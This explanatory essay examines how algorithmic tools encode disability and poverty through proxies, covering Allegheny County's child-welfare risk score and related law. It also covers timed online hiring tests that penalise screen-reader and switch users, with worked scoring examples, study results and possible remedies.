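In October 2021, Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital on a doctor's advice because she was refusing her bottle. She was dehydrated and malnourished. On 10 November the county received a report from ChildLine that both parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed to eat. The county took her into custody eight days later, according to *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024), which is based mainly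 on the parents' lawsuit.

The parents believe a caseworker misunderstood them when she recorded two or three feeds a day. They say the family took turns and fed the baby six to nine times a day. In January 2024, a family court judge granted the county's request to seek a permanent home for the girl with her foster parents.

Nobody outside the county knows what part the AFST played in the Hackneys' case. Frank says that when the Hackneys asked how to get their daughter back, a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk". If this is accurate, it conflicts with the county's assurance that investigators never see the score. The county has not disclosed whether the family had a score. The report also described a malnourished baby in hospital, so staff might well have investigated without the tool.

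The case is better evidence of how people can use disability as a proxy without a computer. The lawsuit alleges that a nurse told the caseworker she would not send the baby home because "they all seem to have disabilities". It also alleges that the parents waited five months for services after losing custody. The county would not comment on the lawsuit.

The Hackneys sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors on 29 February 2024, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*. They allege disability discrimination, conspiracy and due process violations. By April 2026 the case was before a federal judge, who refused to dismiss it, NCCPR reported. Such a ruling means the allegations could support a legal claim if true, but it does not decide whether they are true or whether the AFST contributed to the removal.

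### Oregon stops and Allegheny continues

Oregon's Department of Human Services modeled its hotline tool, the Safety at Screening Tool, on Allegheny's. Unlike Allegheny's, it included the child's race and applied a "fairness correction" meant to offset racial bias in the data. On 19 May 2022, a few weeks after the AP's first story, the department told staff by email that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. The department said its aim was to reduce disparities in investigations, according to TheGrio's *Oregon drops tool that used a child abuse algorithm* (2022).

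The timing suggests that the story had some influence, but the department's spokesman denied this in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services ends its use of child abuse risk* (2022). He said Oregon was already changing its screening process. The state replaced the model with Structured Decision Making, a standard procedure that many other agencies use. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had raised concerns about racial bias, welcomed the decision in PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*. Oregon's withdrawal shows that an agency can manage without such a model, but it doesn't show whether the agency's decisions became fairer.

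Allegheny County kept its tool, and in late October 2026 its website still described the AFST as in use. An older page explained the score as a prediction that a child would need to be removed from home, while the newer page by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes it as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Both versions of the tool whose methods the county has published predict placement outside the home, so the new wording equates the proxy outcome with harm.

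### Why the law treats poverty and disability differently

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that classify people by race and a fairly strict test to laws that classify them by sex. Most other distinctions need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court refused to apply strict scrutiny to a school funding system that disadvantaged poorer districts, and in *Harris v. McRae* (1980) it confirmed that poverty alone does not trigger closer scrutiny. V1's benefit variables would probably pass the rational-connection test, because they helped to predict placement and the county has a legitimate interest in protecting children.

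Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), an unequal effect on racial groups does not violate the Constitution unless the government intended to discriminate. A parent making a constitutional claim that the tool's use of benefit records disadvantages Black families would therefore have to prove intent, which would be hard because the county left race out of the model.

The Constitution protects disabled people little more than it protects poor people. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the lenient rational-basis test to people with intellectual disabilities, although the city's treatment of them failed even that test. Federal statutes give disabled people stronger protection, and poor people have no comparable statute. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids state and local governments to discriminate because of disability. Section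 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 does the same for organisations that receive federal money.

The ADA protects people who have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, or a record of one. Depression, schizophrenia, intellectual disability and past addiction can all qualify, but current illegal drug use does not. The Act would cover many people with behavioural health records, though a record does not prove disability, since the problem may have been brief or minor.

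The same kind of predictor can therefore lead to quite different legal arguments.

| Predictor | Whom it identifies | Main federal argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health diagnosis | Mostly people with a disability | Direct use of disability under the ADA |
| SSI | Poor people who are disabled or at least 65 | Use of a close proxy for disability |
| SNAP or TANF | Poor people | None based on poverty itself |
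| Juvenile probation | People with a youth justice record | Unequal effect by race |

SSI is the hardest case because nearly all working-age recipients are disabled, although most disabled people do not receive it. The county could argue that it counts income support and not disability. But the Supreme Court observed in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993) that "[a] tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews", and a government cannot always avoid a discrimination claim by choosing a criterion that only one group meets.

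### Whether a score is discrimination

Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that the ADA bars governments from using screening criteria that single out disabled people. The Act's regulations prohibit criteria that tend to screen out disabled people from a service, unless the criteria are necessary. This rule does not fit child-abuse investigations neatly, because it protects access to services and most parents do not want to be investigated. But the Act also forbids discrimination in government activities generally, and federal guidance from 2015 applies the Act to investigations and removals of children.

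The county's best legal defence would be safety, because the regulations let a government impose safety requirements based on actual risks, but not on speculation, stereotypes or generalisations about disabled people. A risk score is hard to classify under this rule. It is based on real outcomes, so it is more than speculation, but it applies a group average to an individual parent. The county could add that the score only starts an investigation, in which a caseworker assesses the actual family, but a parent might answer that the investigation is itself the harm.

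The ACLU's retraining results weaken any claim that the county needs behavioural health data, because the model ranks families almost equally well without it. These results apply to V2.1, however, and V3's more detailed diagnoses might contribute more to the ranking.

A parent with a good ADA argument may have no effective way to raise it in court. The National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Rights & the Family Regulation System* (2026) lists Pennsylvania among the states whose courts do not accept an ADA violation as a defence in cases to end parental rights, citing a 2016 case. Federal courts generally cannot review state court judgments, so a parent who loses in family court cannot usually ask a federal judge to reverse the decision. A separate lawsuit, such as the Hackneys', may take years, during which the child lives with another family.

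### The 2024 rule and the retreat from 2025

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued regulations under Section 504 that specifically address child welfare. They forbid agencies that receive the department's funding from acting on speculation, stereotypes or generalisations that a disabled parent cannot safely care for a child. They also set standards for assessing such parents' abilities. The regulations make it clearer that disability law applies to agencies like Allegheny's, but they leave open whether a statistical average counts as a forbidden generalisation.

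The federal government then reduced its enforcement of "disparate impact" rules, which can make a practice unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to give enforcement of these rules low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

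This change matters most for arguments about race. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI over unequal effects alone, so they depended on federal agencies to act. A parent who objects that 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others fall under the high-risk protocol has lost the main federal route. Disabled parents can still sue under the ADA, and if a model uses diagnoses directly, they may be able to challenge it without proving disparate impact. But the Justice Department is less likely to help them, and few families can afford to analyse a model on their own.

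State laws on artificial intelligence could fill part of this gap, but they tend to use similar lists of protected groups. Colorado's 2024 law, whose start date legislators later postponed, addressed automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and essential government services. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination named disability and race but not income. It was unclear whether an investigation a family had not requested would count as a government service.

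### Comparing models by their proxy power

Fagan's article, which gave the earlier example of a bank and its divorced borrowers, also proposes a legal test for proxies. A court would compare the model in use with possible alternatives to find which has the least "proxy power", meaning which relies least on information that stands in for a protected characteristic. If two models are equally accurate, the one with less proxy power is the fairer way to reach the same goal. Fagan suggests that where accuracy differs slightly, lawmakers could gradually develop limits on acceptable proxy power. Challengers would have to produce the better alternative, provided they have access to data for testing it.

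The ACLU's experiment comes close to this procedure. It compared V2.1 with a version that had no behavioural health data and found almost the same AUC for both. To complete the test, someone would also need to measure how well each version's remaining variables reveal who is disabled. The ACLU could not have run the experiment without access to the county's records and weights.

Fagan's test would be easier to apply than a search for intent, but it has two weaknesses here. A court would still judge accuracy by how well a model predicts placement, so it could reject a fairer model for failing to predict removals that should not have happened. The test also covers only legally protected characteristics, so a parent could use it to challenge SSI as a proxy for disability, but not food benefits as a proxy for poverty.

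## When time on a test stands in for skill

Employers can run into a similar problem when they test job applicants. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin (2018), an accessibility researcher at IBM, cited Eubanks's account of the AFST and drew a parallel with online tests that treat the time an applicant takes as a sign of skill. People who use assistive technology, such as a screen reader or a magnifier, often need longer, so they score lower than equally skilled applicants who do not use it.

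Time on a test may be a good proxy for skill for most applicants, since people who know a subject thoroughly tend to answer quickly. But assistive technology adds time unrelated to knowledge, and a test that isn't fully accessible adds more. Trewin follows the United Nations in treating disability as a mismatch between a person's needs and the infrastructure around them, and on that view the employer's test causes part of the delay.

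### Where the extra minutes come from

A screen reader turns the text on a screen into speech or braille. A sighted applicant can glance back and forth between a question and four answers, but someone using a screen reader takes them in one at a time and may have to replay some to compare them. Keyboard commands for jumping between questions and buttons save a lot of time, but they work only if the test's designers have labelled those parts in the code. If a button has no label, the user may hear only the word "button" and have to guess what it does.

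Switch control is for people who cannot easily use a keyboard or mouse. In its simplest form, a highlight moves from one item on the screen to the next, and the user presses a switch when it reaches the right one. Suppose a page has 20 items and the highlight stays on each for one second. The average selection then takes 10.5 seconds. A test of 40 questions needs at least 80 selections, because each question takes one to answer and one to move on, and 80 selections take 14 minutes. An applicant who needs two seconds for each mouse click would make the same selections in less than 3 minutes.

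The total time therefore has three parts:

time on the test = thinking + operating the technology + getting past barriers.

Only the first part depends on what the applicant knows. Good design can shorten the second and remove much of the third.

For *Screened Out*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) asked disabled people to try the kinds of computer tests that employers use. Most of the blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers could not interpret the tests. One found that the screen changed without any spoken notice, which led to "a lot of backtracking and duplicative effort". Another, whose screen reader could not read a game about inflating a balloon, ran text recognition on an image of the screen and then simulated mouse clicks on the buttons. This worked, but it took skills that many screen-reader users don't have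 and that the game was not meant to test.

### A thousand applicants for twenty interviews

In Trewin's main example, 1,000 people apply for a job. Fifty are disabled, and five of those use assistive technology. All 1,000 take an online test of their knowledge, and a computer system uses the results, along with résumés and application letters, to suggest 20 people to interview.

To see what timing can do, suppose that the system uses only the test and deducts half a point for each minute beyond 40:

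score = percentage correct − 0.5 × (minutes beyond 40).

| Applicant | Correct answers | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse user | 90% | 40 | 90 |
| Screen-reader user | 90% | 70 | 75 |
| Less knowledgeable mouse user | 80% | 40 | 80 |
| Screen-reader user with a perfect paper | 100% | 70 | 85 |

The first two applicants know the same amount, but the screen-reader user scores 15 points lower and ranks below someone who got twice as many questions wrong. If the twentieth-best score is 86, nobody who needs 70 minutes can get an interview, even if they answer every question correctly.

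Removing disability from the data does not help, because the formula never used it. The minutes spent on the test still reflect disability, another case of redundant encoding. Trewin points out that employers often have no disability data to remove. The ADA bars them from asking applicants about disabilities, and many applicants prefer not to mention one. Trewin cites a field experiment in which cover letters that disclosed a disability received 26 percent fewer positive responses, although the disability was unlikely to affect the work.

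An employer that does have the data might aim for a proportional shortlist. Disabled people make up 5 percent of the applicants, so 1 of the 20 interviews would go to a disabled person. The selection rate would then be 2 percent for both disabled applicants (1 in 50) and the others (19 in 950). But the one disabled person could come from the 45 who do not use assistive technology, and the timer could still keep all five who do from getting an interview.

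Checking those five separately would not reveal much either. If each had the same 2 percent chance of an interview as everyone else, the chance that none of them got one would be

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

A completely fair test would therefore leave all five off the shortlist about nine times in ten. An employer would need results from many more users of the same technology to detect the problem from shortlists alone, and Trewin notes that such data rarely exist. Balanced training data are also harder to collect for disability than for race or sex, because disabilities vary so much in kind and degree.

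Trewin sees more promise in "individual fairness", the principle that similar applicants should get similar results. The first two people in the table both answered 90 percent correctly, so the gap between 90 and 75 is a clear warning of unfairness, and the employer can see it without knowing who is disabled. But the employer has to choose what counts as similar. If that includes test time, the two applicants no longer count as similar, and the comparison no longer reveals the unfairness.

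### Construct-irrelevant variance

Specialists in testing have a name for score differences that come from something other than the skill tested. They call the skill or knowledge that a test is meant to measure its "construct", and the unwanted differences "construct-irrelevant variance". A simple way to write an applicant's score is

X = T + I + E,

where T is the score that the applicant's skill deserves, I is the effect of something irrelevant, and E is luck, such as a good guess. For the screen-reader user, T is 90 and I is −15.

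Luck tends to average out if someone takes a test several times, but the term I does not. The screen-reader user would lose roughly 15 points on every attempt, so the scores would be consistent, and an employer might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

The usual statistics can miss the problem as well. Suppose that five of the 1,000 applicants lose 15 points each and nobody else loses any. The variance of I across all the applicants is then

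0.005 × 15² − (0.005 × 15)² ≈ 1.1.

If the scores have a standard deviation of 10, their total variance is 100, and only about 1 percent of it comes from the timer's effect on the five. That effect would hardly change the results of a study of how well the test predicts performance at work. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA against private employers, similarly warned in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) that a test with good evidence of accuracy for most people may still be inaccurate for particular disabled people.

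Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, distinguish the "target skills" a test is meant to measure from the "access skills" people need to take it. Reading a small font is an access skill in a history exam, as is clicking quickly in an accounting test. A test can measure the target skill well only if everyone who takes it has the access skills or some substitute for them.

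### Does extra time give an unfair advantage?

The usual remedy for a timed test is to give disabled test takers more time. DeFreitas, who trains employers and others on workplace accommodations, gives time and a half as an example. One objection is that most people might do better with more time, so a longer limit could give those who get it an advantage.

Researchers first dealt with this by asking whether an accommodation also helps people without disabilities. Under the "differential boost" hypothesis, which Rodriguez and Thurlow trace to Fuchs and colleagues in 2000, a sound accommodation raises disabled people's scores and leaves other people's unchanged. In 2005, Sireci and colleagues replaced this with a less demanding "interaction hypothesis", under which everyone may gain, but disabled people gain more. If extra time raised the average score from 60 to 70 for disabled students and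 from 75 to 78 for the rest, the result would satisfy only the interaction hypothesis.

The less demanding standard is reasonable, but the 3-point gain for other students suggests that the original time limit was holding back people without disabilities too. If the test is not supposed to measure speed, the examiner has a good reason to extend the limit for everyone.

Hundreds of studies have examined test accommodations, and Rodriguez and Thurlow report that reviews of them generally find improvements for disabled people. The size of the improvement depends on the subject, the type of accommodation and how the examiner provides it. The studies cover many kinds of help, including sign language and reading questions aloud, and many involve schoolchildren. They are good evidence that test formats can keep people from showing what they know, but we can't rely on them to estimate how many extra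 minutes an adult with a screen reader needs in a hiring test.

Speed is sometimes part of the skill. A dispatcher who knows the right answer but takes five minutes to find it may be no use in an emergency. Even then, the employer needs to measure speed at the work itself. A blind employee who is fast on a computer set up with familiar software may be slow on an unfamiliar website with unlabelled buttons, so a timed test on that website would underestimate how quickly that person could do the job.

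### What happened when disabled workers took the tests

Luria and colleagues recruited 17 disabled people. Eleven were seeking or likely to seek hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the participants tried up to eight practice versions of hiring tests, including personality questionnaires, reasoning games and a video interview scored by software. The researchers then interviewed them.

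Nine of the 17 could not complete at least one test because of their disability. Another seven scored below the fifth percentile on at least one, worse than about 95 percent of the comparison group. The worst results came from an arithmetic game in which participants had to evaluate and click on moving equations. Seven people could not complete it, and nine of the ten who did scored below the fifth percentile. Among ten people typical of the comparison group, the expected number scoring that low would be about 0.5.

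Seven participants had a vision disability, and only two of them finished the arithmetic game, scoring in the 1st and 3rd percentiles. Only one managed an attention test that required quick judgements about which way pictures were pointing. It is hard to believe that so many of them were bad at arithmetic or unable to concentrate. People with successful careers also scored low. One lawyer with a brain injury, who argued motions in court, scored in the 4th percentile on one of the games.

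The study has no non-disabled participants for comparison, and 17 people are too few to estimate how common such results are. The researchers used tests from test-preparation websites, which may differ from the versions employers buy. Above all, they did not separate the effect of time from other barriers, so their results do not show how many points a timer takes off a score. The results do support the broader claim that a test's format can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the job.

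Time came up often in the interviews. One participant complained that irrelevant details added reading to tests that were already timed. Another thought all the tests really measured how quickly people process what they see. One of the two websites had a setting for 25 percent more time, and the other offered no specific accommodations.

The video interview used a different proxy, facial expression. Fourteen people recorded nine answers each. The software labelled only 2 of these 126 answers "happy", both from the same person, whose other seven it labelled "disgust". Without recordings of non-disabled people, nobody can tell how much of this pattern was due to disability and how much to a poor classifier. But one participant had a severe facial injury and could not smile or frown, so such software clearly isn't measuring what that participant was like to work with.

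### Monitoring software and recent disputes

Exam-monitoring software raises a related concern because it uses a student's behaviour as a proxy for dishonesty. It typically uses a webcam and microphone to check for signs of cheating, such as a student looking away or a voice in the room. But a blind student may have no reason to face the screen, and a screen reader that speaks aloud may sound like someone dictating answers.

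Extra time can make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the software has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest student in any given minute. Over a 60-minute exam, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

Over 90 minutes, it rises to about 60 percent. A student who gets time and a half for a disability would therefore face more suspicion because of the accommodation, even if their behaviour didn't look unusual. A sensible examiner would at least compare flags per minute instead of total flags.

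The risk extends to software that tracks how students learn or employees work. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which grew out of a 40-person workshop, warns that programs that infer ability from online behaviour may underestimate disabled students. The EEOC's 2022 guidance also mentions programs that rate employees by their keystrokes. Someone who dictates text would produce few keystrokes, however much work they did.

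Most of these examples are predictions about what could happen, and the best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, does not yet provide evidence that it has happened. Derek Mobley, who according to TechTarget describes himself as disabled, Black and over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform. He alleges that the software repeatedly rejected him because of his race, age and disability.

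In July 2024, a federal court refused to dismiss the case, and in May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age claims together, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). The case may settle whether a software company, as well as the employer, is liable for discrimination. But neither ruling found that a disability, or a related way of working, had lowered Mobley's score.

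### The rule that a test must measure the skill

US law addressed the basic problem long before hiring software became common. The ADA's provision on employment tests, which appears in ILRU's *Employment Test Administration*, requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect an applicant's skills and not "impaired sensory, manual, or speaking skills", unless the test is meant to measure those abilities. An employer can test eyesight if the job depends on it, but a quiz about office software should not also be a test of eyesight.

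EEOC's *Tips for Workers* (2022) gives the example of Angela, who has severe arthritis and must take a timed maths test on a keyboard, although the job does not require fast typing. She will fail unless the employer gives her more time or lets her speak her answers.

The rule also covers jobs in which speed matters. The EEOC's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630* says that an employer may set a time limit if speed is one of the skills tested. But the employer may not use the result to exclude a disabled applicant unless an essential part of the job requires speed and no reasonable accommodation would let the applicant do that part. An employer may refuse an accommodation that would cause it undue hardship.

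These protections mostly depend on the applicant asking. An employer generally has to provide another format only if it knows about the disability before the test, although someone who discovers a problem partway through can ask then. Asking means revealing a disability to a possible employer, which most of Luria's participants did not want to do. An applicant who doesn't know that the software deducts points for time may also see no reason to ask for more.

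*McFarland v. City and County of Denver* (2018), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, shows how hard it can be to prove a violation. Chressa McFarland, who is visually impaired, applied for a customer service job and asked to take a computer skills test with JAWS, a screen reader. The city instead had a person read her the questions and enter her answers, with no time limit. She passed the section on email software, even though she could not answer questions about colours and images. But in the web browser section she correctly answered only three of the eight questions that counted, and the city rejected her.

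McFarland argued that three of her wrong answers would have been correct in a newer version of the browser and that she could not see which version the test used. The court ruled against her because she had no evidence that a sighted applicant would have noticed the version, or that she would have known the right commands for the older one. The decision is not binding on later cases, but any applicant who relies on the ADA's rule on tests is likely to have the same difficulty proving that a disability, rather than a lack of knowledge, caused their wrong answers.

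A deduction for time might be easier to challenge. In the invented example, the formula shows that the screen-reader user lost exactly 15 points for time. But the applicant would need to obtain the formula, just as the ACLU needed Allegheny's weights.

The ADA also differs from most anti-discrimination law in its focus on individuals. In its 2022 guidance, the EEOC explains that when companies advertise a tool as free of bias, they usually mean they have compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool. This does not protect a disabled applicant, who can lose a job because of one barrier even if other disabled people score well. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, likewise argue that the law calls for a fundamentally different approach to disability than to other protected characteristics.

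### The federal guidance disappears

The EEOC removed its 2022 guidance and other documents on artificial intelligence from its website on 27 January 2025, as Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*. TechTarget reported that the agency was responding to President Trump's withdrawal of earlier executive orders on AI. When National Law Review checked in March 2026, the guidance and the tip sheet with Angela's example were still missing. A page called "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" remained, but its links to both documents were broken.

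The removal changed no legal duties, because the guidance only explained existing law. But applicants lost a plain account of their rights, and enforcement may weaken too. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has also cut the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, who are important in cases about unintentional discrimination.

The Justice Department's shorter companion document from 2022, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, was still online in July 2026. It tells employers that a test must measure only the relevant skills, and it still refers readers to the guidance that the EEOC deleted.

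Some states have added their own rules. California's, which took effect on 1 October 2025, clarify that an automated hiring system may break state law if it harms applicants because of a disability, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Slater, in *California's Civil Rights Council Approves New Regulations on AI in Employment*, advises employers that they may have to offer another assessment if a tool scores reaction time or dexterity, a case close to Trewin's example. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 would help applicants much less because it requires proof of intent to discriminate, which a designer who adds a timer rarely has.

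### Comparing the remedies

The invented scoring rule can be used to compare some of the remedies. The screen-reader user again gets 90 percent of the answers right and needs 70 minutes. Suppose a more accessible design would save 15 of those minutes.

| Change to the test | Minutes needed | Minutes before deductions begin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40 | 75 |
| 25 percent more time | 70 | 50 | 80 |
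| Time and a half | 70 | 60 | 85 |
| Accessible design | 55 | 40 | 82.5 |
| Accessible design and time and a half | 55 | 60 | 90 |
| No deductions for time | 70 | No limit | 90 |

Leaving time out of the score is the simplest solution if speed does not matter. It works without anyone disclosing a disability, and it protects people who are slow for other reasons, such as a poor internet connection. The employer loses any information that timing would have provided about other applicants' fluency, and unsupervised applicants have longer to look up answers. An employer worried about applicants looking up answers could set a generous time limit and ignore how long people take within it.

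Untimed scoring doesn't remove every barrier. If a screen reader cannot read a graph, the user will get the question wrong however much time they have. Accessible design deals with this more directly by labelling buttons, describing images and letting people answer from the keyboard. Rodriguez and Thurlow argue that fully applying such principles from the start would eliminate much of the need for individual accommodations. However, good design cannot make switch control as fast as a mouse, so a strict timer would still penalise some people.

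If neither change helps an applicant, a different form of test may. The applicant could answer aloud, or the employer could assess the same skill through an interview or past work. The EEOC's *Title I Technical Assistance Manual* advises that a test is most likely to predict a disabled person's performance when it closely measures the skills the job requires. An applicant for a customer service job, for example, could handle a few sample calls with the equipment they would use at work. However, results from two formats may be hard to compare, especially if one is easier or depends more on an interviewer's opinion.

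Trials with disabled users help an employer decide which of these changes a test needs. They can reveal faults such as an unreadable button or a missing description before any applicant loses a job because of them. Luria and colleagues found many such faults with only 17 people. Since each disability affects people differently, no trial can cover everyone, and applicants will still need a way to ask for another format. For most tests of knowledge, the best approach is probably to fix the design, stop scoring time and keep other formats available on request.

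Timing records can still be useful even if they don't count toward the score. If screen-reader users spend ten minutes on a question that takes others one minute, the designers have good reason to look for a fault in that question.

### How far the parallel with Allegheny goes

Trewin's comparison holds in several ways. V1 of the AFST used benefit records as signs of risk, and the imagined employer uses time on a test as a sign of skill. Both measures depend partly on a person's circumstances, and deleting the group label leaves much of the information in place. High average accuracy can also hide errors about individuals.

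The comparison is weaker in one way, because signs of poverty carry some information about risk. Poor children do seem to suffer more harm on average, whereas using a screen reader is unrelated to how well someone knows a subject. The extra minutes it causes are pure error, and an employer that doesn't need speed loses little by ignoring them.

The more important difference is that an employer can measure skill directly, by asking applicants to do some of the work and counting what they get right. The result is still an imperfect guide to how they will perform once hired. Luria and colleagues cite research which found that experts had for decades overestimated how well cognitive ability tests predict job performance. But an applicant's present skill already exists on the day of the test, so a better test can measure it more accurately.

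When someone calls the hotline, the county needs to know what may happen to the child, and redesigning the form or extending the call cannot measure maltreatment that has not yet occurred.

An employer can also measure how much a test's format distorts scores by giving the same people two equally difficult versions, one in the usual format and one in an accessible format, with half of them starting on each. If screen-reader users score 15 points higher on the accessible version and other people score the same on both, the usual format understates screen-reader users' scores by 15 points. The county cannot run an equivalent experiment, because it cannot observe the same child both with and without an investigation.
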